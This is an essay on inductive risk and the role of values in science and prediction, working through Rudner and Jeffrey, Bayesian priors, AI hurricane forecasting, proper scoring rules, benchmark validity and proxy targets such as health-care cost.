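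The proposal appeals to people who worry about whose values count. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, reconstructs the worry as an argument about autonomy: if scientists' moral views shape their findings, those views can close off options for patients, voters or officials who never agreed to them. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, sees a similar tension with the principles of science ethics and offers a renewed defence of Jeffrey. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, answer that scientists could replace their own values with ones the public has endorsed, such as an environmental agency's legal mandate to protect health. This answers the complaint about unelected experts, but it does not help the physician and the veterinarian, who need different standards even if the public endorses both.

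Jeffrey acknowledged difficulties with his view. It presupposes a theory of how strongly given evidence supports a hypothesis, and he thought nobody had a satisfactory one. Scientists would find even a satisfactory theory very hard to apply. The view also looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but held that they could not save the rival view that scientists accept hypotheses.

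### Whether a reported probability is an accepted hypothesis

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted a different hypothesis, namely that the probability is *p*. She could be wrong about that too, so she must again decide whether her evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He thought a scientist can be 99 per cent confident that the lot is safe without also accepting a claim about her confidence. Still, he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and he added in a footnote that it might apply again at a deeper level. In the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, logic determines how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis only after someone has chosen a formula for measuring support,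 and Carnap called that choice a practical decision.

Douglas thinks Jeffrey's reply starts an endless series, because a scientist who doesn't accept that the probability is 0.99 has to assign a probability to its being 0.99, then a probability to that, and so on. In a simple case, the series reduces to one number. Suppose a chemist finds it equally credible that the right probability of contamination is 0.05 or 0.15. Her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10, and a user who must act at once needs nothing more. A user who could wait for another test would also want to know that the 0.10 is an average of two quite different figures. The chemist can report both figures too, without accepting either.

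Henschen argues that the series is short in real research. In his version of the dioxin experiment, 25 of 100 exposed rats develop cancer, against 15 of 100 unexposed rats. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if dioxin were harmless. Researchers who follow Jeffrey combine this result with their prior, the probability they gave before the experiment, to calculate how likely it is that dioxin is harmless. They can then ask how likely it is that the prior and the statistical assumptions are right, and after that how likely it is that the experts read the slides correctly and the two groups of rats were otherwise alike. Henschen's series ends there. He adds that researchers can put limits on errors in reading the slides by first counting every doubtful slide as cancer and then counting none. This partly answers Douglas's point about judgments early in research,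 provided that somebody recorded which slides were doubtful.

Stopping there is reasonable, but it is still a decision. Hicks and colleagues point out that there are indefinitely many possible sources of error, and that an analyst can consider more or fewer of them. How many she should consider depends partly on the consequences of reporting a mistaken probability. Suppose a laboratory reports 0.05 when a better analysis would have given 0.15. The mistake would reverse the decision of a clinic with a threshold of 0.1, but would not change the decision of a clinic with a threshold of 0.5. The laboratory can't tell whether its probabilities are accurate enough without some idea of how people will use them. A weaker form of Rudner's argument therefore still holds despite Jeffrey's reply. The scientist no longer has to decide whether the vaccine is safe enough for children, but she does have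 to decide how carefully to estimate the probability.

### Where the numbers come from

An ideal Bayesian agent, the model reasoner of probability theory, has a precise degree of belief in every hypothesis. When new evidence *E* arrives, she revises her belief in a hypothesis *H* by Bayes' rule:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E*).

The rule contains no moral values, but Daniel Steel argued in 2015 that real inquirers often lack the precise beliefs it requires. As Parker and Winsberg explain his argument in *Values and evidence* (2017), scientists must decide how to represent their uncertainty, often by picking a standard distribution, and they can weigh the consequences of error in that decision too.

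The choice of starting distribution can change whether a physician uses a vaccine. Suppose the vaccine laboratory tests 100 vials and finds no virus. If it starts by treating every possible contamination rate as equally credible, the probability that the next vial is contaminated is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Another standard starting distribution, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, makes it 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. A physician who will tolerate at most 0.7 per cent would refuse the vaccine on the first figure but use it on the second. After 10,000 clean vials, the two figures would be about 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, both well below her limit. Steel's argument is therefore strongest when data are scarce, and in such cases the laboratory can at least report both results.

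Parker and Winsberg's own argument is harder to answer in this way. Scientists who study complicated systems can't calculate with everything they know, so they use a computer model in place of some of that knowledge. The model simplifies and distorts, and its makers tolerate different distortions depending on what they most want it to get right. A national weather service may care more about rainfall and surface temperature at home than about the weather in Antarctica. With other priorities, it would have built a somewhat different model and would report somewhat different probabilities from the same evidence. Modellers often can't correct for this afterwards. They may have represented one process in a way that compensates for errors in another, so improving the first can make the whole model perform worse.

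This influence comes from modellers wanting accuracy about some quantities more than about others, whereas the one Rudner described comes from judging a false alarm to be better or worse than a miss. A defender of the value-free ideal could reply that the modellers are choosing which question to answer, which the ideal permits. But their choice also affects the answers to other people's questions. Someone who asks the same model about winds high above the ground gets a probability that depends on other people's interest in rain.

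### What an ideal scientist could avoid

Dressel tests whether the trouble comes only from human limits by imagining a perfect scientist, who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science first. She has to decide whether to use a model in a study, and using it will lead to true results with probability *p*. Each outcome has consequences for science, which Dressel gives a weight *T*, and for the world outside, which get a weight 1 − *T*. The scientist should use the model if *p* is above a threshold equal to the loss from false results divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from true ones. This threshold has the same form as the clinic's.

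Suppose false results would cause a loss of 1 for science and 9 outside it, while true results would bring a gain of 1 both for science and outside it. If *T* is 1, only science counts and the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If *T* is 0.5, the loss is 5 and the gain is 1, so the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. A scientist whose *p* is 0.7 would use the model in the first case but not in the second.

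Dressel concludes that inductive risk does not force the scientist to make moral judgments, since she can always set *T* to 1. One might object that setting *T* to 1 is itself a moral judgment that the outside harm may be ignored. Dressel replies that ignoring a harm differs from intending it. A funding agency may ignore the damage a rejection does to an applicant's career, but it may not reject someone in order to cause that damage. He also thinks that the judgment that the harm may be ignored only restates the value-free ideal, because any rule implies that people may follow it.

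That reply shows that a scientist can make a value-free choice, but not that the scientist is entitled to. Dressel accepts that even the perfect scientist should sometimes take outside harms into account. His setting also does little to answer Steel, because he grants that values may have helped determine what *p* is a probability of. He argues only that once people have settled such matters, the scientist need not reopen them in each decision.

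### Fitting beliefs into a report

Even an adviser with precise beliefs has to put them into a report that other people can read. Rudner assumed that scientists must report hypotheses as accepted or rejected. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Katie Steele (2012) argues that his conclusion holds for any set of categories coarser than the adviser's beliefs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33 per cent and "about as likely as not" for those between 33 and 66. An adviser who thinks the probability of a flood is somewhere between 25 and 40 per cent could defend either phrase. Choosing "unlikely" might leave a town unprotected, while choosing "about as likely as not" might lead it to spend money on defences it doesn't need. Steele also strengthens Rudner's reply about probabilities by distinguishing private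 decisions from public ones, since a scientist chooses what to tell a government even if she doesn't choose how confident she is.

The adviser could avoid the categories by writing "25 to 40 per cent". Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can keep hedging their claims in this way until no uncertainty of practical importance remains. They can give ranges, say what is possible given current knowledge, or make a result conditional on an assumption. He wanted policy advice to be as well established as the fact that coal burns. Steel objected that even well-confirmed theories are less certain than that. Heavy hedging can also make advice useless. A forecaster could be almost sure that a hurricane heading for Florida will come ashore somewhere between Texas and Maine, if it comes ashore at all, but a mayor couldn't use such a broad forecast to plan an evacuation.

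Hicks and colleagues see the core of the argument from inductive risk as a conflict between avoiding error, which leads analysts to hedge more, and being informative, which leads them to hedge less. An analyst can ease the conflict by giving a narrow range and a wide one, each with its probability, and letting readers choose. But she still has to decide which models to use to calculate the ranges, and how many.

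Henschen borrows another form of hedging from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Suppose seismologists put the probability of no major earthquake at 0.95. They could accept that hypothesis outright and sound the all-clear, or they could tell residents to leave if being at home during an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing. At a 5 per cent risk, staying becomes the worse choice at that ratio. Schurz cites the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. A court sentenced a group of experts to six years in prison over the reassurance people had received beforehand, and an appeal court later acquitted all but one, whose sentence it reduced. Schurz thinks the case shows why scientists should give advice only in the conditional form. That form does leave the values to the residents, although a frightened family would find it harder to use than an all-clear.

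Henschen concludes that the critics have not refuted Jeffrey, but is undecided whether Jeffrey's picture of science is right. This conclusion is fair about the regress but less convincing about public advice, because Steele's difficulty arises even if the scientist never accepts anything in private.

### Models that output probabilities

Much of the case against Jeffrey concerns the limits of human reasoners, and computers don't share all of those limits. Johnson concedes that predictive models, because of their computing power, may come closer than scientists do to ideal Bayesian agents. Their probabilities might then merely reflect the evidence, without any act of acceptance that could carry a moral risk. She offers this as a possible defense of the value-free ideal but doesn't try to settle whether it succeeds.

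A model has one clear advantage over a scientist, which is that it has no private opinion to round off or phrase tactfully for an audience. But a number between 0 and 1 is not always a probability, as the clinic's cost-weighted scores showed. Somebody has to check the scores against outcomes and decide that they are close enough to release, which is very like the acceptance that Rudner described. The engineers make a single decision for all the patients and clinics that will use the model. More computing power doesn't remove the earlier choices either, and Johnson, citing Parker and Winsberg, says it can let the effects of those choices build up.

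Johnson argues that the concession would apply to few real systems, because most classify cases or trigger actions instead of only reporting a probability. Engineers could change some of these systems to show users the underlying number, but not all of them. A self-driving car, for example, has no time to consult its passenger before it brakes.

Johnson's other reason is that scores influence the people who read them. The makers of COMPAS, software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, assign it only the first step in handling a case and leave interpretation and planning to practitioners. A judge could use the same score to decide on bail or to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble. This is Jeffrey's division of labour in principle, but Johnson points to evidence that such scores sway judges' rulings, often with greater disparities in sentencing for people from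 marginalised groups. A judge can reasonably rely on a good probability, but the division fails when the judge treats a high score as a recommendation without asking how bad each error would be. Makers who can foresee this share responsibility for the result.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Hurricane forecasting suits Jeffrey's proposal much better. Many users share one forecast, each knows their own stakes better than the forecaster does, and everyone learns within days where the storm went. AI has also made the forecasts more accurate. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. A Google DeepMind model now makes three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts and can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

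Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 scenarios bring hurricane-force winds to a certain town, and that such shares have been well calibrated in past storms, so the probability is 0.12. Taking a boat out of the water costs its owner $500, and a hurricane would destroy a $20,000 boat left in. She should take it out at any probability above 500/20,000, or 0.025. A factory would lose $3 million by shutting down and $10 million if the storm caught it running, so its threshold is 0.3. The owner should therefore move her boat, and the factory should stay open. A yes or no from the forecaster would have misled one of them, but the probability lets both choose well without the forecaster knowing anything about their finances.

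Yet developers still have to decide which parts of the forecast to improve. Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert who has advised the center, called DeepMind's model by far the best-performing computer model forecasters had ever seen. However, it predicted Isaias's strength less accurately than the center's own blend of several models.

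If developers train one model to predict both a storm's track and its strength, they need some way to compare the errors. They could minimise *w* × (track error) + (1 − *w*) × (strength error), where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. They can't work out from weather records how many kilometres of track error are as bad as an error of 10 kilometres per hour in wind speed, because that depends on who will use the forecast. A town that may lie outside the storm's path mainly needs to know the track, while a hospital certain to be hit needs to know the storm's strength to judge whether its building will hold.

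DeepMind has no separate hurricane model. Ferran Alet, who leads its cyclone work, told AFP that the company pushes its everyday weather model to its limits, and that it pursues extreme weather because this is the hardest challenge. His stated reason is technical rather than moral, but the choice still affects whose forecasts improve. Parker and Winsberg do not think such priorities are especially prone to wishful thinking, and that worry would be misplaced here, because a developer who cares more about a storm's track than its strength has no reason to make storms look weaker than they are. But the hospital gets a less accurate probability than it might have had, and it can't correct that by adjusting its own threshold.

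The center can reduce the conflict by taking a storm's track from one model and its strength from another, but its specialists must then judge which models to trust for a given storm and how quickly to follow a change. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. The center issues updates every six hours, and its director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that human forecasters provide continuity. Some smoothing makes a forecast more accurate, because a sudden jump may be noise. But if a forecaster held back a change she believed in because people stop trusting a forecast that keeps changing, she would be weighing the public's reaction, and the boat owner would no longer get the best current probability.

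Most residents don't work out thresholds. Brennan says his staff translate the forecast into hazards, and that people really need to pay attention to those. A family told to expect dangerous flooding can act on that more easily than on a probability of 0.12. But to give such guidance, forecasters have to decide how likely a flood must be before they tell people to prepare, and the same threshold applies to every household.

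## Whether measures of accuracy are neutral

Reasonable measures of accuracy can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so somebody has to choose a measure before either model can be called more accurate. Choosing the more accurate model for users who will act on its probabilities may therefore require a view about harm.

Suppose a clinic tries two models on the same 100 people, 20 of whom have a disease. Model A gives 10 people a probability of 0.9, and 9 of them have the disease. It gives the other 90 a probability of 11/90, or about 0.12, and 11 of them have it. Model B gives 50 people a probability of 0, and none of them has the disease. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.4, and 20 of them have it. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but A is good at picking out a few people who are very likely ill, while B is good at ruling people out.

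### Five measures of the same predictions

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. The clinic treats any probability of at least 0.5 as a yes and counts the right answers. Engineers often call this share "accuracy", although there are other ways to measure accuracy.

The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. Log loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If one of the 50 people B gave a probability of 0 had been ill, B's Brier score would have risen by only 0.01, but its log loss would have been infinite.

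The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks people. The curve plots the share of ill people flagged against the share of healthy people flagged as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half.

Net benefit measures how useful a model is at one threshold *t*. It is the share of all people the model flags correctly, minus *t*/(1 − *t*) times the share it flags wrongly. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss.

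| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 88% | 80% | A |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.106 | 0.120 | A |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.367 | 0.337 | B |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.81 | B |
| Net benefit at threshold 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 | A |
| Net benefit at threshold 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 | B |

People can reject some measures without a value judgment. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects to score best by reporting her true probabilities. The Brier score is proper because a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *s* expects a squared error of (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *s* equals *p*. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects an average distance of 0.42 if she reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if she reports 1, so the measure rewards exaggeration. *Evaluating time-to-event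 forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reports a simulation in which a forecaster with distorted predictions did better on an improper score than one who had used the same information correctly. But the Brier score and log loss are both proper and still rank A and B differently.

### The costs behind the measures

The two scores disagree because they weight costs differently. Let a false positive cost *c* and a false negative 1 − *c*, where *c* lies between 0 and 1. The decision threshold is then *c*/(*c* + 1 − *c*) = *c*, so a user with these costs says yes to everyone whose score *s* is at least *c*.

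Users whose *c* is above *s* will miss an ill person with score *s*, at a cost of 1 − *c* each. Adding up these costs over all such values of *c*, with a constant weight of 2, gives

∫ from *s* to 1 of 2(1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *s*)².

A healthy person with score *s* gets a false alarm from every user whose *c* is at most *s*, and the sum is

∫ from 0 to *s* of 2*c* d*c* = *s*².

These are exactly the squared errors for a person who is ill and a person who is well. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost to users whose values of *c* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 2 only sets the scale. If the weight is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) instead, the same two sums become

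∫ from *s* to 1 of (1/*c*) d*c* = −ln *s* and ∫ from 0 to *s* of 1/(1 − *c*) d*c* = −ln(1 − *s*),

which is log loss. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace these results to work from 1966 and credit Schervish (1989) with seeing that a proper score adds up the costs of many yes-or-no decisions. Each proper score has its own weighting of cost ratios.

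Comparing the total harm from each model's errors at every value of *c* explains the table. B's errors do less harm when *c* is below 0.275, meaning that a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A's errors do less harm when *c* is between 0.275 and 0.9, and above 0.9 the models are equal. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 9, the total is 80 for A and 30 for B. If both errors count as 1, the total is 12 for A and 20 for B. The Brier score favours A because A does better over a wider range of *c*. Log loss favours B because it gives far more weight to extreme values of *c*, with about 25 times as much weight at 0.01 as at 0.5.

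The share correct puts all the weight on *c* = 0.5. Flores and colleagues report David Hand's 2009 result that, for a calibrated model, AUC averages costs over values of *c* taken from the model's own scores. Model A gives 90 people a score of about 0.12, so its AUC mostly reflects how well it serves users whose *c* is about 0.12. B's AUC gives equal weight to users whose *c* is 0 and users whose *c* is 0.4. AUC therefore assesses the two models by different costs, which nobody would choose to do. AUC does describe how well a model ranks people, and a clinic with a limited number of places may care mainly about ranking. The objection applies when somebody uses AUC to choose a model for decisions about one patient at a time.

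An engineer who reports a Brier score may never have thought about how serious each kind of error is, but justifying the choice of score requires a view on this, as it does for a default threshold of 0.5. The view need not be a moral one. A researcher with no practical decision in view could count only losses to science, much as Levi proposed for beliefs. She would still need a weighting, and the data don't supply one. Even if she decided to spread the weight evenly, she would have to choose how, since the Brier score spreads it evenly over *c* and log loss over the logarithm of *c*/(1 − *c*).

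### Which measures researchers use

Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the measures used in those that tested binary classifiers. The share of correct predictions was reported in 55.8 per cent of these papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3 per cent at FAccT, which specialises in fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8 per cent reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Fewer than 15 per cent of papers used proper scoring rules.

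Flores and colleagues conclude that most researchers use measures that don't suit the decisions their models will inform. They think most real users decide each case separately and don't know their exact threshold in advance, which calls for a proper score. Their counts of which measures researchers use are better supported than this conclusion. Human readers spot-checked a handful of papers and found the counts of the main measures accurate. An analysis using a second language model suggested that the decisions were overwhelmingly separate ones, but the team left this out of its summary because the question required more complex reasoning. Some researchers may also compare learning methods without any particular decision in mind.

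Melissa Assel and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the Brier score, though proper, counts thresholds that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues reproduced a simulated example from Assel's group in which 20 per cent of patients have the disease. A test that rarely gives false alarms had the best Brier score, 0.14, while calling everybody ill scored 0.80. But at a threshold of 5 per cent, calling everybody ill had a net benefit of 0.16 and the test only 0.10, because a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm at that threshold and the test misses too many people.

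They solve this by averaging costs only over a plausible range of thresholds, from *a* to *b*. They raise every score below *a* to *a*, lower every score above *b* to *b*, and calculate the Brier score. They then subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divide by *b* − *a*.

They tried this on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but the recommended threshold has varied between 1.66 and 3 per cent. They compared two existing statistical models with two versions of a method called XGBoost, one trained with an internal threshold of 2 per cent. This modified version had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. For thresholds from 1.66 to 3 per cent, it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662. One of the existing models had the best AUC, and the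 unmodified XGBoost had the best ordinary log loss.

The case gives a good reason to choose a measure that fits the decision. But the modified model isn't better in general, because a doctor who used its scores for a decision with a much higher threshold would do worse than with the original model. Somebody must also choose the range, by judging when the drug's harms outweigh its benefits and what level of risk no patient would accept without treatment.

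Averaging over patients requires a common scale as well. Men deciding about prostate cancer treatment may agree about how bad it would be to die but disagree about how bad the side effects would be. Flores and colleagues prefer the Brier score in this case because it holds the harm of untreated disease fixed while the burden of treatment varies. Net benefit assigns the same gain to every correctly flagged patient, even one who dreads the treatment. The right scale depends on what the patients agree about.

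Because the choice of score can determine which model ranks higher, *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends choosing a score before looking at the data and telling the forecasters which one will be used. Otherwise the developer of model B could report log loss, the developer of model A could report the Brier score, and both could truthfully claim to be ahead. The paper adds that if a decision-maker knows the consequences of errors, the score should reflect them.

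### Comparisons that hold for every user

Some judgments of accuracy, such as those about calibration, don't depend on how anyone weights the costs. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part, which measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies, and a refinement part, which measures how well the forecaster separates people with different outcomes. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart 2026) proves that forecasts that are calibrated by the standard of squared error are also calibrated by that of every other bounded proper score, a class that excludes log loss. It also proves that users can take calibrated forecasts at face value without regret, whatever their costs. An engineer who corrects a model's calibration without losing any of its information therefore helps all such users at once. Judgments about refinement, however, can depend on the score. The paper constructs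 two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose comparison under squared error does not carry over to another proper score, as happens with A and B.

Even calibration is not best for every purpose. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that blood cells in images were cancerous, then practised while seeing an AI model's predictions. Some saw well-calibrated probabilities, some saw overcautious ones from the same model, and some saw only a yes or no. When the novices later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the overcautious probabilities had become better calibrated. Their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Beginners tend to be too confident, and the overcautious probabilities apparently corrected this. A teacher could therefore have reason to show students overcautious probabilities,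 even though these would be worse for a doctor making a decision.

One forecaster can also be better than another for everybody. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a result that *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states in modern terms: adding noise to information never raises the expected utility of someone who uses it well, whatever the decision. A person with more information can ignore the extra part, so having it can't make her expected result worse. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg applied this idea to probability forecasts in 1983. If one calibrated forecaster's information includes everything another's does, the first will do at least as well on every proper score and at every cost ratio.

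Suppose the clinic combines its two models and finds that A's 10 high-risk people are all among the 50 to whom B gave 0.4. The combined model, C, gives those 10 people 0.9, the other 40 in that group 11/40, or 0.275, and the remaining 50 people 0. C is calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.089 and log loss of 0.268 are both better than A's and B's. Weighted by harm, its errors total 30 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and 12 if the two are equally bad. Whatever the ratio, C's total equals the lower of A's and B's, so someone can prefer C to A without judging how harmful a miss is.

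*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) shows that one calibrated forecaster dominates a second if and only if the first's forecasts are more spread out. This means that the second's forecasts could be produced by mixing groups of cases that the first gave the same forecast, then giving each mixture its average. Having all the second's information guarantees that the first meets this condition, but isn't necessary. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that, for several common kinds of forecast, researchers can test for dominance by comparing only a family of simple scores, one for each threshold.

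### How often one forecaster dominates another

The clearest cases of dominance involve the same source at different times. An ideal forecaster who predicts Friday's weather on Thursday knows everything she knew on Monday, so her later forecast should be better for everyone. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves this kind of result for ideal forecasts, which make full and correct use of their information. Real models learn from limited data, so a hospital that adds a blood test to its model may not get the same improvement. The model may pick up chance patterns in the extra input and become worse for some users.

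Patton's *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* finds that all suitable scores rank two forecasters the same way when both use correct models without estimation error and one forecaster's information includes the other's. If any of these conditions fails, as often happens, the ranking generally depends on the score. Krüger and Ziegel give the example of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which deliberately brings together institutions with different sources of information. Two companies that train models on their own private data also have different information.

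There are exceptions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) considers forecasts of proportions that add up to one. Under one definition of their average, all suitable scores rank any two forecasters in the same order, even if their models are wrong. But researchers have to choose that definition, and the paper finds no preferred way to choose it from data.

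Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, measured how often one language model dominates another. They asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for the probabilities of ten kinds of event involving rain or the price of Bitcoin, which gave 60 pairs to compare. Exact dominance was rare. They then counted a pair as comparable if one model was never worse than the other by more than a small tolerance, measured on a scale where the outcome changes the payoff of any action by at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, more than 80 per cent of pairs were comparable, and with 0.1 nearly all were.

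This suggests that large conflicts between measures may be less common than the theory allows. But the experiment covered only four models and two subjects, and at least some of the models were badly calibrated. A tolerance of 0.1 is also generous. By that standard models A and B are comparable, with B ahead, although the clinic's loss is 20 with B and only 12 with A when the errors are equally bad. One pair in the experiment shows a similar reversal. For predictions of rain on a single day, Qwen-Plus was more useful to people who would act at a probability below about 0.5, and Gemini to people who would act only at a higher one.

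A developer can therefore sometimes drop a model that is worse for everyone without asking about anybody's values. Each remaining model is better for some users and worse for others.

### What a benchmark score supports

Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, which combines a prediction problem, a shared dataset, a measure and a public ranking. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) ask what can be concluded from the scores. They draw on validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what can be inferred about a person from a test result. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, which researchers should state and look for evidence against.

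One of their cases is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which used the same long-running survey of American families as Cantrell and colleagues later did. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households. The best *R*² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a lay-off. People were tempted to conclude from these scores that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

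The first step towards that conclusion is to generalise from the test families to similar families. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the evidence supports this step, because the organisers tested the models on answers that nobody outside the organising team had seen. The ranking of the models is much less secure, because the winning model for grades changed more than half the time when researchers repeatedly resampled the test families. So the challenge provides good evidence that all the models predicted poorly, but not that the winner was the best.

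The result is harder to extend to other data. Most studies of outcomes such as reoffending and long-term unemployment also find limited predictability, but one study of people in their forties reached 0.53 for hourly wages. The challenge also covered only some of what people mean by "life outcomes". The survey's families were poorer than average, and adolescence is an unsettled time. The choice of outcomes therefore limits the conclusion as much as the measure does.

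Researchers would also have to rule out poor data before concluding that nobody could do better. The survey had 12,942 features but only 4,242 families. Interviews with 40 of the families turned up facts the survey had missed, including one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that models can predict many life outcomes better than chance, but will very probably predict them poorly from the data usually available. The poor results of Cantrell and colleagues fit this conclusion, but they come from the same survey, so they can't show what better records would achieve.

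Claims about whether life outcomes are predictable also carry inductive risk. Officials who wrongly believe that these outcomes are unpredictable may give up on policies that would have helped people, while officials who wrongly believe that they are predictable may waste public money on models that don't work. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that deciding how much evidence to require involves weighing these harms.

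Using a model for decisions requires still more. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the decision rule must reflect how good or bad its results would be, treat different groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system. A benchmark score may not show that even the first condition is met. For a yes-or-no outcome, *R*² compares a model's Brier score with that of a forecaster who gives everybody the base rate. In the clinic example, *R*² is 0.34 for model A and 0.25 for model B. If misses are nine times as bad as false alarms, a clinic that knows only the base rate of 0.2 should flag everyone, for a loss of 80. Model A also leads the clinic to flag everyone, so it doesn't reduce the loss despite its higher score. Model B reduces the loss to 30.

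## Choosing what to predict

The Brier score, log loss and other measures of accuracy compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so they can't show whether that outcome was the right one to predict. A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need extra care has no direct record of need, so someone has to pick a target from what it does record, such as bills, diagnoses and appointment dates. Such a target is a proxy, a recorded quantity that people use in place of the one they care about, as they use cost for need or rearrest for crime. A model can predict a proxy very accurately and still mislead anyone who treats the proxy as the quantity it replaces.

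### From an aim to a column of data

The hospital turns its aim into a prediction target in several steps. It first defines need, perhaps as how ill a patient will be over the next year. It then chooses something it can count, such as chronic illnesses, and finally a column in its database, such as the diagnoses doctors enter when they bill insurers. The last step misses sick people who can't afford to see a doctor, even though nobody decided to leave them out.

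*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes how a corporate data science team worked through such steps during six months of fieldwork by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas. One project aimed to improve the leads (details of potential customers) that a company sold to car dealers serving people with poor credit. The team came to judge a lead's quality largely by the customer's credit score. That choice favours people who already find it easiest to borrow. Matching each customer with a dealer willing to lend to them could have served the same business aim and been better for other customers. Passi and Barocas found that people negotiated over how to formulate problems but rarely discussed explicitly whether a formulation was fair.

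Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offered machine learning researchers a vocabulary from the social sciences for this problem. A construct is something that people can't observe directly, such as teacher quality. A measure of it is reliable if repeated measurements give similar results, and it has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. As *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains, Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) lists their seven components of validity. The table applies them to a school district that uses suspensions to measure how badly pupils behave.

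| Component | Question | Suspensions as a measure of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Schools usually suspend pupils for breaking rules |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything relevant? | It leaves out misconduct that no adult sees |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | The district could compare it with pupils' own reports |
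| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | It partly reflects how strict each head teacher is |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what it should? | Suspended pupils should have more conflicts with teachers later |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers know about the construct? | If bullied pupils misbehave more, schools should suspend more of them |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | The district may search more bags at strict schools |

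Psychologists have disagreed about whether consequences belong on this list. James Popham, for example, agreed that consequences matter but thought it confusing to call them a kind of validity. Including them means that nobody can fully judge a measure's validity without judging whether its use does harm. Otherwise, researchers can assess validity on the facts once someone has said which construct they care about.

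### Health-care cost in place of health need

Many American health systems use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such algorithm, which affected millions of patients. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the study compared the risk scores and health histories of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Those between the 55th and 96th might get a place, depending on the doctor's advice.

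The algorithm was designed to predict the cost of a patient's care, and it did so well. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so the scores were calibrated for cost in both groups. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses.

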